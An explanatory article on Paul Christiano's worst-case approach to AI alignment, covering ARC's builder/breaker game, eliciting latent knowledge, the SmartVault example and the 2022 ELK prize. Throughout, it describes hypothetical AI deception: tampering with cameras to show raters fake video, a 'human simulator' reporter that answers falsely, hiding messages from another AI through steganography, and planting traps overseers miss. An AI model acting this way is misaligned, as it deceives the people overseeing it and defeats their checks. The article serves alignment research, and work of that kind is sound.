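# Why worst-case framing is said to make AI alignment problems tractable

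## What it means to solve an alignment problem in the worst case

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. The difficulty comes from how developers build modern systems. They choose a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and a score for how well its outputs do on a set of examples. A procedure called gradient descent then changes the numbers little by little until the score is good, so developers do not write out the rules that the system follows. Together, these steps make up a training method, which produces a trained model. Many different models could do equally well on the same examples, and some of them would behave quite differently when used elsewhere.

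Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before turning to theoretical work, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. Misreading an instruction or lacking the skill to carry it out is a different kind of fault. Christiano's own research addresses a narrower and more serious failure, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Christiano (2021) calls this egregious misalignment in *My research methodology*.

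He proposes looking for a training method that avoids egregious misalignment whatever the trained model is like inside. He argues that this could make the research easier, even though a stricter requirement would seem harder to meet. His reasoning draws on the study of ordinary algorithms, where "worst case" has an exact meaning.

### Two ways to judge an algorithm

QuickSort puts a list in order by picking one item as a pivot, moving smaller items to one side and larger items to the other, and then sorting each side the same way. A common version always uses the first item as the pivot. This is usually fast on a list in random order, because the pivot falls somewhere in the middle and both sides are much shorter than the whole. But if the list is already sorted, the first item is the smallest, so each round shortens the list by only one item. Roughgarden (2020) explains in *Distributional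 Analysis* that the running time for n items grows like n log n on average over random orderings, but like n² on sorted lists. For 1,000 items, that is about 11,000 comparisons on average and 499,500 on a sorted list.

An average-case standard scores an algorithm by its expected performance over a stated probability distribution of inputs, while a worst-case standard scores it by its poorest performance on any input of a given size. This version of QuickSort does well on average but badly in the worst case. Another sorting algorithm, MergeSort, does well by both standards because its running time grows like n log n on every list.

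An average is reliable only if the assumed distribution matches the inputs that actually occur. Random orderings are a convenient assumption, but an office that re-sorts a nearly sorted file every night gets the slow case every time. Roughgarden (2020) writes in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* that with a worst-case guarantee, users don't need to understand which inputs matter to them.

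Worst-case analysis is pessimistic, sometimes extremely so. Roughgarden's best-known example is the simplex method for linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a linear function under linear constraints. The simplex method routinely handles problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed contrived problems on which it takes exponential time, so by the worst-case standard it is a poor algorithm. The ellipsoid method, the first algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee for the same task, could not compete with the simplex method in practice, so anyone who trusted the worst-case ranking would have chosen the wrong algorithm. Roughgarden says such rankings assume a "Murphy's Law" model of data, which he finds rather paranoid outside security applications.

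### Christiano's proposal

In Christiano's version, the training method takes the place of the algorithm. Nobody yet knows what kind of thing neural networks learn, how they generalize to new situations, or how they change as developers make them larger, and these unknown facts take the place of the input. Christiano observes that most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on the details of those facts. A researcher with an average-case standard would study existing models, estimate how often a technique fails, and accept a low enough rate. But that estimate requires a distribution, and nobody has a trustworthy one for systems that do not exist yet. Christiano therefore set out to find competitive machine learning algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment.

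One of Christiano's failure stories shows how strict this standard is. Suppose an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each plan it might carry out, then picks the plan whose predicted video human raters like best. Suppose its predictive model also becomes more accurate than the raters' understanding of the world. Some plans will then give the AI influence that the raters cannot see, which it could use to feed the cameras fake video. Fake video can look better than any future that could really happen, so the AI will pick one of these plans. He thought this outcome was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain. But the story contradicted nothing he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to conclude that human ratings could not handle the worst plausible case and to look for another method.

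One reader objected in the comments on the essay that egregious misalignment is what results by default from optimizing hard for almost anything. Christiano replied with a comparison to software. If opening a compressed file made a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger, that would be a strange and extreme failure, and good code should rule it out however the facts about compression turn out. Careless code might well permit it, and in that sense the failure is a default, but it is so far from anything the programmer wanted that one can hope to exclude it entirely. He did not extend this hope to all engineering. He wrote that if asked whether a bridge should stand up even in the worst case, his gut response would be "why would that be possible?"

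The proposal covers only one kind of disaster and leaves ordinary errors to ordinary methods. Christiano describes the belief that this kind of disaster is avoidable as largely "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, and its research follows this approach. ARC is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its recruitment notice, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, describes its mission as aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. ARC's evaluations team became METR, a separate organization. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks there, describes ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract even among AI safety groups. Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, and Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice president of research.

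*ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, a summary on the Alignment Research Center's website, concedes that the center's worst-case approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. As in the simplex problem, a method could fail on contrived cases and still work well on every model that anyone ever trains.

### Why the method must be competitive

Without the word "competitive" the problem has a trivial answer, which is to build nothing. A system that never acts never deceives anyone.

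*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first major report, makes the requirement fairly definite. The report is about training a model to tell people what it knows, including facts they cannot see for themselves. It starts from an "unaligned benchmark", the ordinary system that developers would otherwise train. A solution may use only a little more computation in training than the benchmark, and the resulting model must run in similar time and do about as well at the original task.

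They also consider whether people could avoid AI systems that choose plans too complicated for humans to follow. They worry that such systems may be very effective, which would create strong incentives to build them. Someone might then deploy them despite the risks, even if a safer but more expensive method were available.

Requiring a solution to be competitive rules out some safe responses. Suppose that training produces an accurate model of the physical world that no human can interpret. Declining to use it would be safe, but Christiano counts that as a defeat because a rival who does use the model will outperform anyone who does not. He rejects a method if there is a story in which it ends up uncompetitive, just as he would if there were a story in which it led to deception. He left open how much extra cost is tolerable. He wrote that it would matter a great deal whether alignment made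 training 1.01 or 101 times as expensive, and that only measurement could settle that.

Some people who take these risks seriously don't accept the competitiveness requirement. In the interview with Filan, Christiano described colleagues who think aligned systems can acceptably be somewhat slower or less clever, because they expect people to hold off deploying the alternative rather than risk destroying the world. This is a disagreement about how firms and governments behave, and theory cannot resolve it. Christiano has not become much more optimistic. In *returning to arc*, he wrote in 2026 that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very challenging even after dramatic evidence of severe risk, and less likely than not. If he is too pessimistic, the competitiveness requirement rules out methods that would have been good enough.

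### Reasons for assuming the worst

People who work on AI safety assume the worst case for several unrelated reasons, which they often conflate. Buck Shlegeris tries to separate these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021).

Sometimes an alignment problem involves an opponent. If a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people inspect them for hidden traps, the AI will probably come up with a trap that they miss. Only a tiny share of possible actions would be devastating, but this does not protect them, because the AI is searching for those actions.

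Sometimes nobody is searching for the bad outcome, but most of the available outcomes are bad. Some researchers believe training is like this. Gradient descent isn't aimed at producing a deceptive model, but most of the models it could find may be deceptive. The chance of getting an aligned model then depends only on the proportion of those models that are aligned. If half were aligned, the chance would be a half.

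Shlegeris gives three further reasons for worst-case thinking. First, a researcher who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may still work on scenarios worse than the expected one, because extra progress changes the outcome most when the odds of catastrophe are about even. Second, a project may face a hundred improbable mishaps, such as a terrorist among the people who label the training data, and somebody should work through them and prevent each one. Third, people's plans are generally too optimistic.

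The reason for worst-case framing that is relevant to Christiano's method is generality. Shlegeris illustrates it with the inventors of public-key cryptography, who asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They did not believe that somebody was always listening, but the assumption was simple to state, and a scheme that withstood it would also work in every milder situation. If no such scheme existed, they would learn that privacy required some other means of keeping eavesdroppers away. Shlegeris interprets the demand for competitiveness similarly. Researchers who make it want a solution that does not depend on international coordination on AI, but they need not expect that coordination to fail.

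The two attitudes call for different answers to the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched. Someone who faces an opponent should answer that the scenario is peculiar, but that a powerful process is selecting for this kind of peculiarity, so it will probably happen. Someone who wants generality can grant that the scenario may well never happen, and reply that a solution would work however the facts turn out and that nobody has yet shown that the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible. Proof that the bad case is unsolvable would seriously weaken this second position, but evidence that it is rare would weaken it only slightly.

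Christiano's failure stories are full of scheming machines, which makes it easy to mistake the training process for an opponent too. In these stories, only the AI is an opponent, and it will use any loophole its overseers have left. Shlegeris admits to having confused the two until shortly before writing, and explains that a misaligned model that is running will look for the rare strategy that defeats its overseers, whereas a rare misaligned model that training never produces harms no one. A researcher who supposes that training will produce the worst plausible model is therefore choosing a problem to work on, not predicting what training will do.

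### A higher bar, and what it is supposed to buy

Christiano called his standard "a much higher bar" than usual and acknowledged that it may be impossible to meet. Many people told him it was impossible, since any algorithm would surely go badly wrong under some conditions. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy that survives every plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. He was hopeful partly because, he argued, people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or understand clearly why they can't. By the same reasoning, a failed search would probably identify some simple situations in which egregious misalignment looks inevitable, and those would be valuable in themselves. He also conceded that his problem is far less precisely stated than the problems in those fields.

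If the bar can be met at all, the case for aiming at it rests on five claimed benefits:

- Success has a clear standard, because one plausible failure story is enough to reject a method.
- Work on paper goes quickly, because it is often easier to think of one way in which a method could fail than to describe how it would behave in practice.
- Research can start early, since a method meant to cope with whatever a model learns does not have to wait for the model to exist.
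- Solutions can be combined, because a component that works on every input will also work on the inputs that another component supplies.
- A method that holds whatever the model learns should go on holding as models grow, without a fresh round of tests at each new size.

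## Counterexamples as the test of success

Many machine learning researchers distrust theoretical work on alignment because it gives little feedback. An experiment can contradict a hypothesis, and a mathematician can find a hole in a proof, but an argument about how a future AI will behave can stay persuasive for years without anyone finding out whether it is right. Christiano and colleagues wrote in their 2021 report that they shared much of this worry. They wanted the search for counterexamples to play the part in their research that proof plays in mathematics and experiment plays in the empirical sciences.

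One case of clear failure is enough to reject a method, so nobody has to estimate how often that case would arise or weigh it against the method's merits. A method succeeds, at least provisionally, when people have tried hard to think of a counterexample and can't. ARC organizes the search as a game between a builder, who proposes methods, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples, though one researcher can play both parts.

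### The first round of the game

ARC introduced the game with a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and illustrated it with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault is full of sensors and mechanical devices. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the devices, so they train an AI to do it. This AI chooses actions the same way as the one in Christiano's story about fake video, and ARC calls the part that predicts the video the predictor. The danger is a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, so that the predicted video looks perfect.

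The predictor could hardly get that video right unless its calculations accounted for the tampering. If the owners could ask whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how it worked. So ARC adds a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. The problem is how to train the reporter to answer honestly.

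A round of the game has five steps. First, the builder proposes a method. In ARC's first round, the builder suggests training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault during training, so people can follow everything it does and any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes a reporter trained this way will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow.

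Next, the breaker describes a test case, a way the world might be. This one supposes that the predictor and the human observers both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones. A Bayes net is a network of variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room or what the voltage on a wire is, with rules for how the probability of each one depends on the variables that influence it. A real neural network would be much messier. ARC accepts the simplification because the case is logically consistent and physically possible, and a method meant to work for any predictor has to work for this one too.

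The builder then describes the kind of reporter that training should produce in this case, which ARC calls the direct translator. It converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country".

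In reply, the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, called the human simulator. It looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree on every training example because people believe the truth there.

| What happens | When | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
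|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a clumsy robber | Training | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | Training | No | No |
| A robber takes the diamond behind a perfect false picture | Later use | No | Yes |

Both reporters get the same score in training, so gradient descent on that score doesn't favor the honest one. If the people labeling the examples ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

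In the last step, the builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, either by asking for more details and looking for a contradiction in them or by arguing that training would find the direct translator after all. If this succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method. In this round the builder has no good answer. ARC thought the method might well work, since translating the predictor's own understanding could be the most natural way to answer questions, but rejected it because nobody could show that training would avoid the human simulator. Later rounds try richer training data and penalties meant to favor honest reporters.

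ARC hoped that the game would end either with a method ready for experiments or with a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of.

### When the breaker wins

To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

A model understands the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about diamonds and rooms. The builder therefore cannot excuse a false answer from such a model as a misunderstanding.

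For the answer to be unambiguously wrong, the question usually has to be about something concrete and easy to understand, even if people couldn't follow the events that led to it. The case also can't be borderline. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off has plainly stolen it. If the thief replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, it is much less clear what an honest reporter should say, so the breaker can't use that case.

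If a model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but denies that the event happened, it most likely knows that its answer is wrong. A predictor that expects the camera to show a diamond because a fake will be sitting there must have taken the fake into account. The human simulator meets all three conditions. It gives wrong answers to simple questions no matter how well the predictor understands the situation.

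These conditions exclude many possible counterexamples. Suppose an AI understands viruses while its overseers believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes influenza. Christiano and colleagues would not accept a false answer about miasma as a counterexample, because the people asking don't have a clear enough idea of what they mean. But they would accept some cases that sound philosophical. For example, if somebody secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, it is unambiguously wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

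ARC calls this limited version of the problem "narrow" ELK and thinks that solving it may be enough for safety, because if the world is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy. By the time that is debatable, something has already gone wrong.

### Working without a definition of knowledge

The requirement that a model "know" its answer is wrong seems open to endless dispute, because ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and doesn't expect to state the problem formally until it has solved it. In place of a definition, the report lists features that together make a strong case that a model knew its answer was wrong.

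Suppose the reporter says the diamond is in the room when a robber has left a fake in its place. The question concerns a physical object, and "yes" and "no" are very different answers. People broadly understand what visible effects a missing diamond would have, and the AI understands how people talk about diamonds. The diamond's location also matters for predicting the video. Some feature of the AI's calculations tracks that location and improves the AI's predictions, including its prediction on this occasion.

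ARC doesn't claim that knowledge requires all these features, and it has no way to check for them in an arbitrary model. A breaker might construct a case that has all of them but in which, intuitively, the model still doesn't know. The builder could then argue that it doesn't, and the players would have to use their own judgment. ARC saw little need for such arguments about the methods it had considered by 2021, because their failures were obvious. It expected that by the time anyone could seriously dispute whether an AI "really knew", research would have made significant progress.

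This is a reasonable way to begin, and mathematicians similarly leave a step informal when they are confident they could fill it in. ARC holds itself to the same condition. Players may leave a counterexample vague, but they should always be able to make it more precise, and they count it as a failure if they try and can't.

The report works this out in unusual detail for one example, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by three fixed rules. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they infer objects from how the totals change. The predictor tracks individual cells. To answer whether an object is in a certain place, the direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds the probabilities of all histories that contain that pattern. The human simulator reduces the cells to totals and works out what a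 person would infer from them. ARC sketches both as short computer programs, so there is little doubt about how they differ.

The standard is much clearer for rejecting a method than for accepting one. A clear counterexample is enough to reject a method, but a failure to find one depends on who looked and for how long. One commenter on *My research methodology* noticed that Christiano wants a method for which people can't think of a plausible failure, which is weaker than a method that has none. Christiano doesn't expect to prove that any method is safe. He hopes at most for some convincing arguments and several years in which people try to find a plausible failure story but can't. Two researchers could agree about every counterexample and still disagree about whether those years were enough to accept the method.

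### What counts as plausible

A breaker with no limits could defeat any method by supposing that it fails, so the test depends heavily on which counterexamples count as "plausible". ARC excludes, for example, a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". ARC expects ordinary techniques for steering training away from such arbitrary models to deal with this one, but doesn't think those techniques alone would deal with the human simulator.

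The alignment researcher Rohin Shah liked the general approach but asked Christiano how he could tell that a failure story was compelling enough to send him back to look for a new method. Shah was thinking of Christiano's years of work on iterated amplification, a proposal in which people break hard tasks into easier pieces, work on them with AI assistants, and use the results to train better assistants. By about 2016, critics were already saying that it would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Shah wanted to know what had changed when Christiano later presented a problem that looked to Shah like a clearer and more general form of the same objection, and started work on a different algorithm.

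Christiano answered that he considers a story "basically plausible until proven implausible", which is a low bar. He thought he had probably always been able to tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail. But until the middle of 2017 he had also thought that something like it could work without too many big changes, and he saw no clean line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. His answer puts the burden of proof on the builder. It helps less with Shah's practical question, because a method can count as broken for years while its inventor has good reasons to keep repairing it.

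Builders can sometimes meet this burden. One of Christiano's own failure stories concerned imitative generalization, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the same data as the AI. In the story, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads its predictions off the simulation. The method would then provide no incentive to learn how atoms make up the things people care about, since those facts would complicate the model without improving its predictions. Christiano found that the story was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the same computer. But he could easily repair the story by having the AI use concepts that were lower-level than human ones, or just alien, and he decided that this version could probably happen.

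Christiano can also narrow which failure stories count. If all his methods look doomed and he has no new ideas, he checks whether the stories conflict with what he knows about the world. He may then add an assumption that seems to make alignment possible, and discard any story that violates it. This is sensible, but it means a rejected method could later become acceptable without being changed.

Another commenter pointed out that a looser standard of plausibility brings Christiano's approach closer to guarding against everything logically and physically possible, while a stricter one makes it more like asking what will typically happen. Christiano replied that this was a spectrum and that he saw no need for a firm cutoff, so long as the most plausible remaining failure became less plausible over time. A later reviewer admired the essay but called its standards for a plausible story and a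 doomed method "judgment calls". That matters little for methods that fail in fairly ordinary ways, but it would matter much more for a method whose only known failures were bizarre, because the verdict would then depend entirely on how plausible a failure must be to count.

### The comparison with cryptography

Christiano admits that theorists who study algorithms usually mean something more exact by a hard case than he does. Their hard case might be a particular graph (a set of points and connections) on which an algorithm runs slowly. They can list every point and connection, but nobody can write down every fact in a story about the world. He concedes that their intuitions about hard cases are better grounded than his. Still, he thinks the difference is usually one of degree, because theorists also start with a vague hard case and rarely need to write out the whole graph to see how an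 algorithm will behave.

*My research methodology* cites the early days of modern cryptography as a precedent. Researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories gradually turned into definitions such as semantic security, which means roughly that an eavesdropper with realistic computing power learns nothing useful about a message from its encrypted form. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a person that a claim is true without revealing anything else, developed similarly. People worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them.

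Christiano acknowledges that most of theoretical computer science gets through this informal stage quickly. He attributes this partly to the field's taste, which has shifted away from work that is hard to formalize. He also says that very few people had tried his approach to alignment, so it was not clear that the informal stage had lasted unusually long. His examples show that an informal standard can become a formal one, but not how often this happens, since he picked two cases in which it did. ARC later moved toward targets that it could state mathematically.

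Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, found the same comparison discouraging and asked why Christiano did not. Christiano wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic if he studied real analyses that were wrong in subtle and surprising ways. His impression was that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system easily, and that the systems fail because people don't give security enough priority. He guessed that for almost any existing system with a security proof, he could quickly describe an attack that the proof didn't cover. He also doubted that the two fields were so alike, because alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary in the first place. If he is right about security proofs, people would still have to imagine failures that fall outside even a good formal definition.

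### A version for probable claims

Another way to deal with unlikely counterexamples is to argue about how likely they are. The alignment researcher Abram Demski points out in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game does not require worst-case reasoning. A builder can instead claim that a method will probably work. If the breaker replies with a far-fetched counterexample, the builder has to state an assumption that makes it improbable, and the breaker can then attack that assumption. The breaker can also look for cases that fit all the builder's assumptions and still end badly.

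In ARC's game, the builder's first method fails once the breaker describes the human simulator and the builder can't rule it out. Under Demski's rules, the builder could reply that training tends to find simple reporters and that the direct translator is probably simpler than the human simulator. The breaker might then describe a predictor so alien that translating its calculations would be very complicated, and the two players would have to argue about how likely such a predictor is. Demski adds that an unlikely counterexample may still be serious if the breaker could obviously produce many more like it, because together they could be too probable to dismiss.

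Demski also prefers to see the game as cooperative. The two players are mapping the same set of proposals, and each is mainly responsible for avoiding a different kind of error. A helpful breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection to a rough plan, the plan is promising enough to be worth stating more formally. Played well, the game starts with loose ideas and becomes more exact as the plans improve.

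This version suits people who care about likely outcomes, but it is less simple than ARC's rule. The players have to agree on how much risk is too much, and they may have no better way to estimate the risk than before. Alex Turner argued in the comments that the game can also draw researchers away from simple and promising methods.

### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for a good enough ELK method, which let people who had not invented the standard use it. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the features of the world that had made earlier methods fail, and an entry had to cope with all of them at once or argue that some were impossible. For example, translating from the predictor's concepts to human ones could be arbitrarily complicated. The predictor might compute what people would mistakenly believe before it computed the truth.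 Tampering might be so thorough that nothing anyone did afterwards would reveal it.

An entry qualified for $5,000 if defeating it would require the breaker to add something new to the test case. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't already considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. People could send in a rough outline and ask whether they were on the right track. ARC warned that the rules of the game were not fully precise and that it would award the prizes at its discretion.

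The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, according to its *ELK prize results*. About one proposal in six won a prize, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

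The number and quality of the submissions surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. Most, though, explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the entrants' ideas converged more than it had expected. This is fairly good evidence that people can learn the game from a written description. ARC sorted about 90 percent of the submissions into a few families according to the counterexamples that defeated them.

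Some entrants noticed that the direct translator's answers depend on what really happens, while the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, so they proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter can get this reward if it uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, picks one of the many possible worlds that fit the video, and answers as if that world were real. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these entries got only honorable mentions.

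A more popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. Sixteen of the winning entries that ARC listed take this approach. The simplest counterexample is steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. The reporter could give false answers and still pass information to the second AI through its choice of words. ARC thought this trick would be available in practically any situation, so it again gave only an honorable mention to the entries that the trick defeated. Other entrants foresaw the problem and limited the possible answers or required them to be consistent with one another. The breaker could defeat these versions only by assuming that the reporter could efficiently hide information in claims that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered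 this a substantial extra assumption about the world and gave these entries prizes.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalize a reporter when its answers change a lot but the predictor's internal state has changed only a little. In a series of robberies, for example, a thief might put a false picture in front of the camera a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and the camera misses the switch. The direct translator would give nearly the same answers about the last two robberies, but the human simulator's answer would change from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes what it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

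Other decisions were less clear. Several people proposed penalizing reporters that rely on too many parts of the predictor. ARC could defeat one version of this proposal with a counterexample that was technically new but had the same structure as one in its earlier report, and it admitted that this made it a little ambiguous whether such entries deserved a prize. Most of these entries had other features that required a more complex counterexample, so ARC did not have to settle the question for them. ARC also acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It judged all of the entries itself, so the contest did not show how often separate judges would have reached the same verdicts.

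## Ruling out proposals on paper with simple cases

To test an alignment method by experiment, researchers must write code, collect data, train a model and look for failures. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they could "test" many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one such experiment. Their first reason was that a single bad case refutes the claim that a method works in every case, whereas describing how a method typically behaves takes experiments. Their second was that anyone trying to refute the claim can pick a case simple enough to work through by hand, because the claim covers every case.

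### A maximum and an average

Suppose there are two training methods and three ways the world might turn out. The table gives an invented loss for each combination, where 0 is perfect and 100 is a catastrophe.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 2 | 90 | 90 |
| Method B | 10 | 12 | 15 | 15 |

If researchers will accept a loss of at most 20 in the worst case, the loss of 90 in case 3 is enough to rule out method A. Someone who found that entry first would not need to fill in the rest of the row or know how likely case 3 is.

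The average loss of method A is p₁ × 1 + p₂ × 2 + p₃ × 90, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three cases. If those are 98, 1 and 1 percent, method A averages 1.9 and method B about 10, so A is better. If they are 50, 30 and 20 percent, A averages 19.1 and B 11.6, so B is better. To reject A for an average loss above 20, a researcher would have to show that case 3 has a probability above about one in five. Nobody can supply such figures for AI systems that don't exist yet. Roughgarden adds that a designer who settles on a distribution may "overfit" to it, tailoring the algorithm so closely to the assumed inputs that it does badly on others.

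*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) attributes the central place of worst-case analysis in the theory of computation to this kind of mathematical convenience. It also illustrates the drawback with graph isomorphism. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the names of their points. Nobody knows an algorithm that tests this in polynomial time for every pair of graphs, but almost all pairs are quick to test. The problem is therefore still unsolved by the worst-case standard, even though programmers have long been able to solve it for ordinary graphs.

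### Searching by counterexample

Christiano is looking for a training method x such that, for every plausible world y, x is safe in y. This claim is awkward to tackle directly because it combines "there is" with "for every". One commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that researchers in programming languages have a standard way to split such claims up:

1. Choose a method and start with an empty list of worlds.
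2. Look for a world in which the method fails. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, add that world to the list.
3. Find a method that is safe in every world on the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 deals with one fixed method, and step 3 deals with a short list of worlds, so nobody has to consider all methods and all worlds at once. Researchers use the same loop to make computers write programs. ARC's list of obstacles for entrants to its 2022 contest worked like the list in step 3.

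When a computer runs this loop on a small enough problem, it can check every possibility in step 2 and prove that no counterexample exists, but in alignment research, step 2 ends when people run out of ideas. Another commenter therefore found the promise of speed misleading. Calling a method a solution means claiming that it works in every plausible story. To justify that claim, researchers would presumably have to understand how the method behaves, which is the slow work they had hoped to avoid.

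Christiano answered that researchers can iterate fast until they reach a method whose failures are hard to imagine, and he thought they were a long way from one. Once they reach it, he said, they would look for a good explanation of why nobody can come up with a failure story, and they should start giving more priority to applied work. He expects worst-case reasoning to save time early in the research, when most proposals are bad, but he doesn't promise that confirming a good one will be quick.

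### Cases that fit on a page

ARC's usual toy case is the predictor from the first round of its game, which reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net defines the probability of any complete state of the world as the product of the probabilities of each variable's value, given the variables that directly influence it. "Inference" means calculating the probabilities of the unobserved variables from the observed ones.

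A tiny example has three variables: whether a false picture stands in front of the camera, whether the diamond is in the room, and whether the video shows a diamond. Suppose the human observers consider three states possible:

| State | Observers' probability | Does the video show a diamond? |
|---|---|---|
| No false picture, diamond present | 90% | Yes |
| No false picture, diamond gone | 9.99% | No |
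| False picture, diamond gone | 0.01% | Yes |

When the observers see a diamond on the video, they can rule out the second state. Their probability that the diamond is really there becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.0001), or about 99.99 percent. The predictor's calculation includes the fact that the planned actions will put up a false picture, so it might give the third state a probability of 99 percent. The direct translator, which puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, will answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator, which answers as the observers would, will answer that it is there. This example is small enough to check by hand, unlike a large neural network with billions of numbers.

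ARC expects any real predictor to be messier than the Bayes net, with a mix of rough rules of thumb, different models for different situations, and algorithms that nobody has thought of. It uses the Bayes net anyway because the method is meant to work for any predictor. It had also tried other simple cases, including a predictor that makes logical deductions, and run into similar counterexamples.

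Toy cases are more useful to the breaker than to the builder, because failing in one is enough to show that a method doesn't meet the worst-case standard, while a method that succeeds may still fail in a more complicated case. ARC planned to move on to messier predictors once it had a method that handled the simple ones, and it expected that stage to involve experiments.

The breaker isn't allowed to simplify everything, either. Christiano rejects a failure story if its model is too weak to understand language or know roughly what people want, because he isn't worried about models like that. The predictor in a toy case therefore has to be both simple and very capable, which he accepts even though the combination is odd.

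### Whether the standard makes the problem impossible

This approach helps only if some method can meet the worst-case standard. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, objected that such assumptions usually make machine learning problems impossible. He had in mind the "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert and Macready (1997) showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that an algorithm that performs better than others on one class of problems performs correspondingly worse on another.

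For example, a program has to guess each digit in a sequence of three zeros and ones before seeing it. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever the program has seen so far, the next digit is 0 in half of the sequences still possible and 1 in the other half, so every program averages exactly 1.5 correct guesses over the eight. Unless the program guesses at random, one of the eight sequences contradicts every guess it makes, so its worst-case score is zero however well it is designed.

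AISafety.info's *what are the no free lunch theorems* quotes the alignment researcher David Dalrymple, who concluded that a problem is too easy if every program scores zero in the worst case, because every program then ties for the best worst-case score and there is nothing left to design. Steinhardt replied that people need an acceptable result, and that the best worst case will usually be unacceptable.

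If researchers lower their limit from 20 to 5 in the table of losses, method B still has the better worst case, but it fails because its largest loss is 15. Method A could still pass on average, because its average loss is 1.9 with the first set of probabilities. An average can never exceed the largest number in it, so any method that meets a limit in the worst case also meets it on average, but the reverse is often false.

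Dalrymple agreed, and said that finding the best method is usually easier when methods are judged by their worst case, because only one case counts for each method, whereas every case with any probability affects the average. Reaching a fixed standard is harder in the worst case than on average, and in machine learning it is typically impossible. ARC can reject methods as easily as any theorist, but it needs one that meets a fixed standard, because the method that leads to the least deception in the worst case may still lead to disaster.

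Christiano replied to Steinhardt that it depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but it is sensible to ask for low regret. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's work, describes regret roughly as how much worse a learner does than the best model in hindsight. For a program that predicts digits, regret is the number of mistakes the program makes minus the number made by whichever rule on a fixed list makes the fewest over the whole sequence.

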